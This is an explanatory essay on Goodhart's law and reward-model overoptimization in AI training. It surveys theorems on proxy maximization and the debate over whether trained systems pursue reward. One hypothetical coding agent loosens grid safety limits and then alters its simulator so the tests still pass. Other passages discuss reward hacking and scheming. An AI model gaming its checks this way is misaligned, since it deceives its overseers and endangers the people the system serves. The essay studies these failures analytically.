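# Goodhart's law under argmax selection and under optimization that stays near its starting policy

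## What are proxies, argmax selection and distance from a starting policy?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once people optimize it hard. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone tries to use it for control. Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also gives the popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law matters for artificial intelligence because designers can seldom write down exactly what they want from a system, so they optimize something easier to compute instead.

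Suppose a coach wants good basketball players but knows only the candidates' heights. Playing ability is the coach's true objective, and height is the proxy, the score the coach optimizes in its place. Height is a reasonable proxy because tall people play better on average and height itself helps. The example comes from *New paper* (2018), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which notes that the best player at the time was only 6'3" and that a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably be worse.

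### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort such failures into four kinds. They consider a system that can be in one of many states s. The true objective gives each state a value G(s), which the person in charge cannot observe, and the proxy gives it a value M(s), which that person can observe. Optimizing means permitting only states with M(s) ≥ c, and a higher threshold c means more optimization pressure. They add in a footnote that pressure can also work by making some states more likely, which is closer to what training does to an AI system.

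Regressional Goodhart is the mildest of the four. The proxy M equals the true objective G plus random noise, so selecting for a high M also selects for high noise. If G and the noise are independent and both normally distributed around zero with equal variance, a candidate who scores 4 has an expected true value of 2, and a candidate who scores 8 has an expected true value of 4. The proxy overstates the true value by more as scores rise, but a higher scorer still has a higher expected true value, so with noise of this kind the effect is disappointing but not harmful. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable, because every inexact metric diverges from its goal at extreme values.

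Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches a region where the observed relation between proxy and true objective no longer holds. It can do real damage, and the argument about catastrophe depends on it. For example, a basketball coach who drafted strictly by height would have picked Robert Wadlow first. Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. The coach could not have foreseen this problem from ordinary data on height and ability, because people like Wadlow are too rare to noticeably change the correlation.

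Manheim and Garrabrant split extremal Goodhart into two forms. In one, model insufficiency, the proxy is a simplification that fits well where people made their observations and badly elsewhere. Their formula is M = G(s) + G′(s), where G′ is the error from the simplification, not a derivative. Suppose the true value is G(s) = s − 0.01s³, and a designer who has only seen states between 0 and 1 fits the straight line M = s. The error is then 0.01s³, which at s = 1 is 0.01, too small to notice. As s grows, G peaks at about 3.85 near s = 5.8, falls to zero at s = 10 and reaches about −5.3 at s = 12, while M keeps rising. A better estimator is possible in principle, but the designer fitted this one before anyone had optimized the system, in a range where the cubic term is tiny.

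The other form is a change of regime. Below some value a of the proxy, G = M + x; above it, G = M + y, where y differs from x. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, an instrument may read too low once the wind exceeds what it was built for, so readings at the top of its scale go with more damage than the usual relation predicts. The change may also be in the world, since wind speed varies with height differently above the atmospheric boundary layer than within it. Wadlow's disorder is a change of regime too. This form is worse for anyone who hopes to stop optimizing in time, because measurements taken below a carry no information about y. A smooth error like the cubic term grows gradually, so careful measurement on the way up could reveal it.

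Selection pressure alone produces both the regressional and the extremal effect. Causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene on the system. Height and basketball skill are correlated, but practising basketball will not make anyone taller, and raising every pupil's grade does not teach them anything. Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with goals of its own. Candidates who know that the coach drafts by height may lie about theirs. Manheim and Garrabrant also include under this type the (possibly apocryphal) story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras and found people breeding cobras to collect the money. An adversary can use any of the other mechanisms, for instance by deliberately steering the selection into an extreme region.

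### Training a language model against a reward model

For language models, the proxy is usually another neural network. A policy is the rule by which a system behaves. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a given prompt. Developers first train a network to predict text and then fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good answers. The result is the starting policy, also called the base, initial or reference policy. Lambert describes it as the strong, general model from the previous stage of training.

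Next the developers collect comparisons, in which an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Lambert's *Lecture 2* gives the example prompt "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence". The annotator picks the answer that explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones over the answer that ends with "it's basically just physics".

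The developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. The standard method, as Lambert describes it, uses the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. If two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that an annotator prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. The trained network can score any text, including text unlike anything the annotators compared.

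The next stage is reinforcement learning. The developers repeatedly sample responses from the current policy, score them with the reward model, and change the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The classic method also subtracts a penalty from the score for drifting away from the starting policy. Much current training replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers, for example to mathematics problems, and the check is then the proxy.

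A reward model is a proxy for annotators' choices, which are themselves a proxy for what the system's users will want. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 explainer on the mathematics, acknowledges the gap between annotators' choices and users' wants but sets it aside, as most experiments do. Because it is impractical to ask humans about every response at every stage of training, researchers often use a second, fixed reward model in place of the true objective and call its score the gold reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used this method in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to measure overoptimization, the stage at which the proxy score still rises while the true objective falls. In a recent version of the experiment, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the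 gold model and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its judgements.

Overoptimization differs from overfitting, though the two are easy to confuse. When a network overfits, it memorizes its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy scores higher on the proxy even on new prompts, but its scores no longer reliably reflect what the proxy was meant to measure. Lambert mentions long, confident answers that are unhelpful, and policies that repeat rare tokens (the word fragments from which a model builds text) because a quirk of the reward model gives them a high score.

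### Reaching for the top, and moving away from the start

Argmax selection means choosing the available option with the highest proxy score, however unusual it is. If the options are all possible texts, or all possible plans, the chosen one may be something that no existing system would produce.

Best-of-n is a much milder form of argmax selection. It draws n responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Lambert accurately writes this as an argmax over the n samples, but because they all come from the starting policy, a response that the policy would give once in a billion tries will almost never appear among 64 samples. Best-of-n doesn't change the network's parameters.

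Local search improves one candidate in small steps. Gradient descent, which is widely used in machine learning, is a local search. At each step it computes which small change to the parameters would improve the score fastest, and makes that change. Early stopping means ending the search before the proxy reaches its maximum.

To say how far any of these procedures has gone, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new policy P and a starting policy Q it is

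D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x and the natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. Suppose a starting policy answers some prompt politely half the time and curtly half the time, and training shifts this to 90 percent polite and 10 percent curt. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats. An unchanged policy scores zero. If P gives any probability to an output that Q rules out entirely, the divergence is infinite.

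The measure is asymmetric, and swapping the two policies in the same example gives 0.51. Lambert therefore warns in *Lecture 10* that the usual phrase "KL distance" is colloquial, since a true distance is the same in both directions. Summing over all possible texts is infeasible, so in practice one samples responses from the new policy, computes their log-probabilities under both policies, and averages the differences.

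OpenAI's explainer illustrates the size of a nat with a procedure that draws from the starting policy until an output lands in some chosen set, then keeps that output. The procedure's divergence from the starting policy is −ln of the probability that a single draw lands in the set. Confining a policy to outputs that it used to produce one time in a hundred therefore gives a divergence of ln 100, about 4.6 nats. Best-of-n is close to keeping the top 1/n of the distribution, and its exact divergence, if no two outputs tie, is ln n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 64, that is 3.2 nats. Reaching 10 nats takes an n of roughly 60,000, so in practice best-of-n cannot move a policy very far from where it started.

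A distance measure makes it possible to limit how far optimization moves a policy. Aouad and colleagues state the problem in a now common form: among all policies whose average KL divergence from the starting policy is at most K, find the one with the highest expected proxy reward. When K is small, the solution can shift only slightly towards high-scoring responses. As K grows, the solution concentrates on fewer and higher-scoring responses. Once K is large enough, it puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response the starting policy could produce, which is argmax selection. Distance-bounded optimization lies between the starting policy and this extreme, using a penalty, a budget or early stopping to keep the policy within some distance of its start.

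### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) distinguishes two clusters of processes that are called optimizers. A selection process constructs a candidate, gets feedback on how good it is, and tries again, and only the final output matters. Demski's example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that tries many variants of a solution and gradually settles on a good one. A control process gets only one try. For example, a heat-seeking missile travels one path, correcting as it goes, and each correction affects which paths remain open.

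On one reading Demski considers, selection and control differ in how much effort it takes to evaluate an option. If evaluation takes so little effort that a process can check every option, it can output the maximum, which is argmax selection. If evaluation takes too much effort, the process has to commit to one option and make it a good one, which is pure control. Demski doesn't think effort fully explains the distinction, because a thermostat with perfect information about the temperature would still be a controller. A process can also belong to both clusters. A chess program plays each game once, so it is a controller, but it picks its moves by searching through many possibilities. Demski offers no formal definition and admits to still being somewhat confused about the distinction.

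Gradient descent lies between the selection and control clusters. It resembles selection in that it can run for millions of steps before anyone uses the result, and the quality of the intermediate versions doesn't matter. But instead of comparing a list of candidates, it scores its current point, computes which direction improves the score, and takes a small step that way. Each step determines what it can try next, and large parts of the space never get a score. Demski classifies gradient descent as selection and treats the restriction to small steps as a bit of control added inside the search for efficiency. On either description, gradient descent doesn't fit well with the model of an optimizer that searches a vast space and takes the best point in it.

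The mismatch affects how one measures optimization. Demski starts from a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky to measure an optimizer's power by how small a target it hits within a space of possibilities. KL divergence from a starting policy is a closely related measure, in which the starting policy determines the odds of hitting the target by chance. Both measures suit random sampling, where hitting a smaller target takes more draws. Neither depends on how a process reached its result, and Garrabrant has asked how Goodhart's law works when that process is gradient descent.

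Extremal failure requires an optimizer to leave the region where somebody has checked the proxy against the true objective. Argmax selection over a vast space will usually leave that region, because the highest-scoring option need not be close to ordinary ones. But in the cubic example, where the proxy M = s has no maximum, an optimizer that moved gradually from s = 1 to s = 11 would still end with a lower true value than it started with. If it stopped at s = 5, it would nearly quadruple the true value. Does the case for extremal failure need an optimizer that reaches the maximum, or only one that moves far enough?

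## Under what conditions does maximizing a proxy over a large space end badly?

In its strongest form, the argument that maximizing a proxy ends badly has four premises:

1. The proxy is wrong somewhere. It omits something people value, or it overrates some of the options.
2. Past some point, raising the proxy further uses up things that people value and the proxy ignores or underrates.
3. The optimizer keeps raising the same proxy until it reaches the maximum, or comes as close to it as one likes.
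4. People value what the optimizer has used up so much that the gains elsewhere do not make up for it.

People therefore end up worse off than if nobody had optimized anything. Nearly everyone agrees that real proxies are wrong somewhere. Most of the theorems assume that the optimizer reaches the maximum, so they are mainly about whether the losses at the maximum outweigh the gains.

### More options, more disappointment

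Even a proxy with no systematic bias tends to overrate the option with the highest score, an effect called the optimizer's curse. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and someone estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option overestimates its value by 0.85 on average. The example comes from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler, quoted in EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*.

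The optimizer's curse gets worse as the number of options grows, because more draws make an extreme error more likely. If every option is worth zero, the highest estimate averages about 1.5 standard deviations above zero with ten options, 3.2 with a thousand, and 4.9 with a million. The growth is slow because large normally distributed errors are very rare. The expected disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good, and it shrinks when one is much better than the rest, because that option usually gets the highest estimate anyway. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some figures that came from a faulty simulation, but the corrected figures show the same pattern.

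*The optimizer's curse and how to beat it* (Muehlhauser, 2011) recommends a Bayesian remedy. The chooser starts with a prior distribution over how good options tend to be, updates it on each estimate, and picks the option with the highest posterior mean. If all the estimates are equally noisy and share a prior, as in the example of regressional Goodhart, the chooser still picks the option with the highest estimate but expects less of it.

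When some estimates are noisier than others, choosing the highest estimate can mean choosing a worse option. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Option A has an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 1, and option B has an estimate of 4 with an error variance of 9. The posterior means are 1.5 for A and 0.4 for B, so choosing the higher estimate selects the worse option. A vast space contains many options unlike any that people have evaluated, and a proxy's errors are probably largest for those options. But even B's expected value is above zero. For maximization to do actual harm, high scores must be systematically associated with low true value.

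### What happens to the things a proxy omits

Limited resources are such a reason in the model from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). The model describes the world by a list of attributes that people value. Each attribute has a minimum value, and more of each is better. Increasing any attribute uses resources, and only states within a fixed resource limit are possible. True utility depends on all the attributes, while the proxy depends on only some of them and rises with each one it includes. A robot gradually changes the world within the resource limit, and its proxy score approaches the maximum possible.

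If this process settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy score, so the state could not have been the maximum. The robot need not be hostile to the omitted attributes to do this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal", since people may care little about what the proxy omits.

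Their example is a system that recommends content. People care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. Attention is limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The designers can measure revenue and engagement much more easily than well-being, so they use the sum of those two as the proxy. Suppose no value can fall below zero, and the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement, the proxy rises steadily from 2 to about 14. True utility rises to 20, when all four values are 5, then falls to about 14, when revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero.

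Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a condition, compactness, under which the damage can be arbitrarily large. Compactness means that for every utility level u, the set of states within budget that have utility at least u is closed and bounded, ignoring the lower bounds on attributes. Roughly, going far enough in any direction then leads to a state that is either over budget or worse than u. The theorem is that compactness holds if and only if, for every u and every incomplete proxy, optimization ends at or below u as long as some omitted attribute can fall low enough.

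The proof that compactness leads to harm uses the same kind of swap. Among the states worth at least u, one has the highest proxy score. From there the robot can still raise the score by reducing the omitted attribute and increasing an included one. Every state with that higher score is worth less than u, so any optimization method that reaches the maximum score brings utility below u. Under some technical conditions, compactness follows from diminishing returns, meaning that the extra utility from an attribute, relative to its extra cost, shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

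In the same model, however, true utility rises with the proxy throughout some neighbourhood of the starting state if two conditions hold. The first is that the robot is efficient, meaning that it never destroys an attribute the proxy omits without using the resources this frees. The second is that the proxy includes the attributes that currently give the most utility for the resources they use. A designer could let the robot work within that neighbourhood, choose a new proxy at its edge, and continue. Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that choosing the new proxies requires measuring every attribute, and that people who could do this would hardly need a proxy.

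### When is the maximum worse than the starting point?

Neth, a philosopher, accepts that omitted features fall to their minimum but denies that compactness explains when this does harm. A small example with two nonnegative features, happiness x and beauty y, shows why. True value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the budget is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. True value is highest, at about 6.64, when both features are about 3.32.

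Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), and the optimizer raises happiness (x) without changing beauty (y) until the budget runs out. After that, it can raise happiness further only by reducing beauty.

| Happiness x (the proxy) | Beauty y | True value x + y |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

True value rises a little and then falls well below where it started. A world that starts at (2, 2) is worth 4. Under the same rule, it joins this path at (4, 2), where it is worth 6, and its value also ends at 4.25. Maximizing the proxy from that start leaves people slightly better off than doing nothing.

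Compactness holds in this example whichever state the world starts in, so it can't be used to distinguish the harmful case from the harmless one. The theorem guarantees harm only if beauty can fall low enough, and here it cannot fall below zero. Neth finds the condition too weak in this respect.

It is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a floor. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)), which ranks all states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. The optimizer follows the same path to the same bad outcome. But every affordable state now has a utility of at least zero, and without the lower bounds the affordable states extend indefinitely, so compactness fails. A limit on how bad things can get should not determine whether optimizing happiness ruins a world.

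Neth proposes two conditions instead. Minimal Balance requires that in every state where true value is highest, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. If this holds, maximizing the proxy always misses the best state. Actual Balance is stronger. It requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and that every state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one. If this holds, maximizing the proxy leaves people worse off than they were. In the example, Minimal Balance holds for both starting points. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3), because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but fails from (2, 2).

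Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. The condition is that a world with the omitted features at their minimum is worse than ours, and the optimizer will drive them to that minimum. The theorem then follows almost immediately, so the main question is whether the condition is true of a given proxy. Neth thinks it often is, because the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded. A university department that maximizes its publication count might gain from publishing more papers that are each slightly less significant, but no number of insignificant papers would make up for having no significant ones. The condition is less plausible for a proxy that omits only minor things, or for a starting point as poor as (2, 2).

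### Proxies that omit nothing

A proxy can include every feature and still weigh them wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that if no feature of a possible state can be raised without lowering another, some proxy that rises with every feature has its maximum at that state, however little people value it. In Neth's example, the proxy 20x + y includes beauty, and its maximum is still at (4.25, 0). But the harm depends greatly on the size of the error. The proxy 2x + y gives beauty half the weight it should have, and its maximum is near (3.74, 2.74), which is worth 6.47 out of a possible 6.64.

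Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that are right almost everywhere. In their example, an AI system controls a railway junction with two switches and so four settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last is a crash. If a proxy matches the first three values but gives the crash a score of 1, it is wrong about only one setting, but an optimizer that reaches its maximum will crash the trains. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, and a proxy could be right about more than 99.9999 percent of them and still give the worst one the highest score. In a continuous world, a similar proxy can pass any test that samples states and allows a small error rate, because the false peak can be so narrow that the samples miss it.

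These results show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the narrow peak in their proof as not particularly natural. To estimate how likely that is, they would need a distribution over the proxies that training produces, which their model does not include.

### The theorems concern the limit

All of these theorems concern the end point of optimization. As Neth says explicitly, they don't imply anything about how soon true value falls without further assumptions about the optimizer's path. On the path from (3, 3), true value is back at its starting level when x reaches 4, which is 94 percent of the proxy's maximum, so all of the net harm comes in the last 6 percent. But the theorems are also consistent with an optimizer that gives up all beauty at the outset by going straight from (3, 3) to (3.1,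 0), which roughly halves the true value for a tiny gain in the proxy.

One of Cross and colleagues' optimizers shows how much the rate can matter. It multiplies each state's initial probability by e^(k × score) and rescales the results to add up to one, so a larger k means more optimizing power. Suppose a million ordinary states score 0.9, one disastrous state scores 1, and all are equally likely at first. At k = 10, the probability of disaster is still below three in a million. It reaches one half only at about k = 138, whereas argmax selection would pick the disaster immediately.

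In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue for concern even though finite models, data and computing time always keep training short of the optimum. They worry that strong optimization could still pass the point where the proxy breaks down, which nobody can locate in advance. Neth's example fits this worry, since the steady rise of x gives no sign of the turn at 3.58. Neth considers stopping once things get worse, but warns that the decline can be hard to notice. Not knowing where the breaking point lies is a reason for caution, but it does not show that a particular system will reach it.

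### How much information a safe proxy must carry

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a proxy must carry an impractically large amount of information about people's preferences before it is safe to maximize. This is a stronger claim than that some proxies lead to bad outcomes when maximized.

In the model, an outcome is an entire future history, such as all the requests, data and logs that a coding agent will ever receive. The true reward gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer has to choose the proxy without knowing which outcomes the environment will allow. The agent knows the environment and carries out whichever policy has the highest expected proxy reward, so the model assumes argmax selection from the start. The attainability of an outcome is the probability that a capable agent trying to bring it about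 would succeed, averaged over the environments the agent might be in.

Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a safety threshold, which they set between two reference values. The first, contemporary value, is the best that a policy can achieve on average with no information about the environment or people's preferences. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little damage. The second, primordial value, is the best average result of competently maximizing a reward function unrelated to what people want. Marklund and colleagues expect primordial value to be far lower, because a highly capable agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal.

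Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer who foresaw this could forbid it, but they think there are too many such possibilities to list.

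Their Theorem 1 puts a number on the difficulty. If the agent's average true reward is at least the threshold T, then

I ≥ (1/a) × D(T ‖ P + σ/2).

Here, I is the mutual information, in bits, between the true reward and the proxy. The designer's message about people's preferences must be at least that long. The number a is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. P is primordial value, and σ is the standard deviation of the true reward around it. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with the given probabilities. The bound is large if outcomes are hard to attain, or if an arbitrary goal leads to results far below the threshold.

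The proof is easiest to follow in a simple case from Marklund and colleagues. Each outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. Suppose that 1 percent of outcomes are safe and that each outcome is attainable with a probability of one in a thousand, independently of the others. Most policies lead to safe outcomes even though most outcomes are unsafe, so an agent that picks a policy at random usually does no harm.

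Now suppose the outcomes are sorted at random into a thousand groups, and one group is chosen at random to be attainable. This gives the same probabilities as before. The agent brings about the outcome with the highest proxy score in the attainable group. The designer does not know which group that will be, so a safe outcome must have the highest proxy score in nearly all of them. Without any information about the true reward, the top outcome of a group is safe 1 percent of the time. Raising that to 90 percent takes at least D(0.9 ‖ 0.01), or about 5.5 bits, per group. Because rewards are independent, information about one group does not help with another, so the total is at least about 5,500 bits. Dividing the information unevenly among the groups cannot lower this total, because KL divergence is convex.

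Whether the bound is prohibitive depends on the numbers. With an attainability of one in a billion, the same calculation gives 5.5 billion bits, or about 690 megabytes. That is a huge amount for people to supply as explicit judgements, but it is small compared with the text developers use to train a language model, which could supply it if enough of that text bears on people's preferences. Marklund and colleagues reach a far larger figure for the coding agent by supposing that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe proxy would need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But their bound counts the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, which may be far fewer than the bits needed to write out a whole history. The two counts are similar only if safe histories are extraordinarily rare among all possible ones. That may be true, since most random histories are gibberish,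 but the theorem does not establish it.

The most doubtful part of the theorem is its assumption that rewards are independent across outcomes. Under this assumption, an agent that learns a blackout on Monday is bad learns nothing about a blackout on Tuesday. A reward model is useful because it generalizes from the comparisons it was trained on, and the assumption rules this out.

Marklund and colleagues partly address this problem in Theorem 2. They divide outcomes into cells, where all outcomes in a cell have the same reward and the rewards of different cells are independent. The same bound then holds with the attainability of cells in place of that of single outcomes. Broad cells can make the bound very small. For example, an agent may be very likely to produce some history of the grid in which the lights stay on, even if it has almost no chance of producing one exact history.

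They reply that similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, every policy has one certain result, and an agent that can attain one outcome in a cell can attain them all. A cell is then no more attainable than its members, and the bound stays as large as before. This is reasonable for narrow cells, but it doesn't fit a cell like "the lights stay on", which contains histories with every possible pattern of weather and demand. An agent can attain only the histories that match the weather it gets. However, Theorem 2 treats the division into cells as known, and in practice part of the difficulty is conveying which differences matter to people. How much information a safe proxy needs therefore depends on how far people's preferences follow broad categories that an AI system can learn.

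None of this applies to an agent that stops well short of the maximum. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently constrained agent can use a proxy that carries very little information to improve on contemporary value.

### What counts as catastrophic?

Later in 2026, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy published a different definition of catastrophe in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. In an early version of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, they had used the value of pursuing an unrelated goal as a reference, and they now call that definition problematic. Whether it makes sense depends on what a capable agent with an unrelated goal would do, which is part of what the argument is supposed to establish. The change doesn't affect the mathematics of Theorem 1, but it weakens the case for calling every result below the old threshold a catastrophe.

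The new definition also has two reference values. Baseline value is what people get if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value is the average value of a course of events that is independent of people's preferences and has the simplest possible description, in the sense of the shortest computer program that generates its probabilities. A result V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value).

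Any result at or below baseline is catastrophic to degree 0. At degree 1, the agent has undone everything that makes the present better than an arbitrary state of the world. A robot that knocks over a vase does harm, but the harm is close to 0 on this scale. The scale also separates misaligned agents from malicious ones, since a malicious agent could make the result far worse than an arbitrary state.

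Marklund and colleagues calculate baseline value and orthogonal value for an artificial world, a 48-by-48 grid of squares. People want to be near one randomly placed square and far from another. Their past efforts have brought them close to the good square, and without the agent they would continue towards it. Baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the starting position and 3.7 from expected progress. Orthogonal value is 0, because a path unrelated to people's preferences is as likely to pass near the bad square as the good one. A result of 3.9 or less is then catastrophic to degree one half.

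Their more intuitive example is a player who has spent a long time building a city out of blocks in the video game Minecraft. An arrangement of blocks with a very short description, such as random blocks or empty air, will almost certainly contain no city, so orthogonal value amounts to losing the city. It will almost certainly also lack whatever the player would hate most, which in their example is a city of buildings shaped like giant spiders. This part of the argument is informal and depends on measuring simplicity with an ordinary programming language.

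The definition also gives a way to measure the loss in Neth's result. Actual Balance guarantees that maximizing the proxy leaves people worse off than before, but it doesn't determine by how much. If we treat the empty world (0, 0) as the orthogonal state, the fall from 6 to 4.25 is catastrophic to degree 0.29.

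## Do trained AI systems actually pick the maximum?

The theorems assume a search that maximizes a proxy. For a trained AI system, such a search could happen in three places. Developers search over parameters when they train the network. The trained system may search over plans when it decides what to do. The software that runs it may also rerank several sampled outputs, as best-of-n does. In practice, none of these searches covers every possible option, though the reasons differ.

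### Sampling several outputs and keeping the best

In best-of-n, the winner falls in the top fraction q of the starting policy's outputs, ranked by proxy score, with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. With 64 draws, the winner comes from the top 1 percent about 47 percent of the time, and from the top millionth about once in 16,000 runs. A single round of reranking therefore returns an output that is fairly ordinary for the starting policy.

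Mild selection can add up quickly when its results feed back into training. Suppose developers train the policy to imitate its own best-of-64 outputs, then sample and rerank again. If the imitation were perfect, the best of 64 draws from the new policy would match the best of 4,096 (64 × 64) from the old one. Five rounds would match the best of 64⁵ draws, which is just over a billion. A response that the original policy gives once in a billion tries would have about a 66 percent chance of appearing among that many draws. Real imitation is imperfect, so these figures are only illustrative.

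### Training as a search over parameters

Training a large network does not come close to finding the maximum over all parameter settings, because gradient descent searches locally and developers stop it when they run out of budget or see no more improvement. Reinforcement learning restricts the search further, because the policy produces the experience it learns from.

In the simplest policy-gradient method, the system takes an action a in a situation s and receives a reward R. The training algorithm then changes the parameters θ by

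Δθ = α R ∇ ln π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave to that action, α is a step size, and ∇ gives the direction in parameter space that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. Suppose a cleaning robot picks up litter 20 percent of the time when it sees some, and a single parameter, the log-odds of picking it up, controls this. The robot happens to pick some up. With a step size of 0.5, a reward of 1 raises the probability to 27 percent, and a reward of 2 raises it to 36 percent. The reward sets the size of a push towards whatever the robot just did. An action the robot never tries gets no such push, however large the reward for it would have been.

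The AI researcher Alex Turner drew a general conclusion from these mechanics in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Prominent writers on AI risk were then predicting that a capable system trained by reinforcement learning would care about the reward signal itself and take control of it if it could. Turner (2025), in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, restates his reply as three claims: the definition of reward does not make it the trained system's goal, reward functions in realistic settings do not represent goals, and systems trained this way will not primarily try to optimize the reward signal.

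Some textbook algorithms are guaranteed to converge on a policy with the highest possible reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of every state of the world and passes the value of each reward back to the states that lead to it. If the largest reward available to a person were a drug on the other side of the world, a person following the resulting policy would travel there to take it. People don't behave like this, and Turner thinks real AI systems won't either, because the guarantee requires conditions that the real world does not meet, such as trying every action at least once, which would soon destroy a robot.

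One objection is that gradient descent still finds policies that earn a lot of reward, even if it misses the best one. Once a system understands its situation well, "do whatever I expect to earn reward" will tend to outscore "try to complete the task", and training favours what scores higher. Turner's answer relies heavily on exploration. Suppose training has taught an agent to seek raspberries, which give a reward of 1 each, and the agent could now walk through a maze to a blueberry that gives 100. If it cares about raspberries and can predict that eating the blueberry would change its tastes, it may stay out of the maze and so never have the experience that would have changed it.

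Critics found the example odd because an agent that can predict how a reward would change it can presumably predict the reward too, and game-playing algorithms that plan with a learned model of the world are built to pursue that reward. The disagreement is about whether the agent judges possible futures by predicted reward or by the values it has already learned. Turner's example assumes it uses its learned values.

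A more damaging reply is that reward and the task can diverge in training without any exotic exploration, because graders make mistakes on ordinary examples. If annotators sometimes prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a policy that aims at their approval will outscore one that aims at being right, on prompts already in the training data. Removing every such case would take extraordinary care. The higher score is a reason to expect training to move a policy toward pursuing reward. Turner is right that it doesn't prove a trained system will do so, since gradient descent is local and builds on whatever computations the network already performs.

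Turner also argues that selecting for something doesn't generally produce an agent that pursues it. Evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, but few people spend their lives trying to maximize it. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that accompanies reward in training. If the robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for reaching red objects. Critics accept the logical point but disagree about the human example. They argue that people do have a fairly strong desire for healthy grandchildren, and that more generations of selection would probably strengthen it.

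*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, takes a position between the two. It agrees that reinforcement learning need not produce a system with reward as its goal, so predicting one is a substantive claim. It still calls it natural to give special weight to goals "in the vicinity of" reward. These goals vary widely. One system might care about sensor readings, another about human graders' judgements, and another about numbers in a database. All three could behave identically in training and very differently afterwards.

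Turner has since withdrawn part of the 2022 essay's argument, which held that reward-seeking would need to take hold early in training, before a system had any concept of reward. Language models learn what reward is from pretraining text, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now considers direct reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously. OpenAI has tested for reward-seeking by making a model choose between what its grader rewards and what its users or developers prefer.

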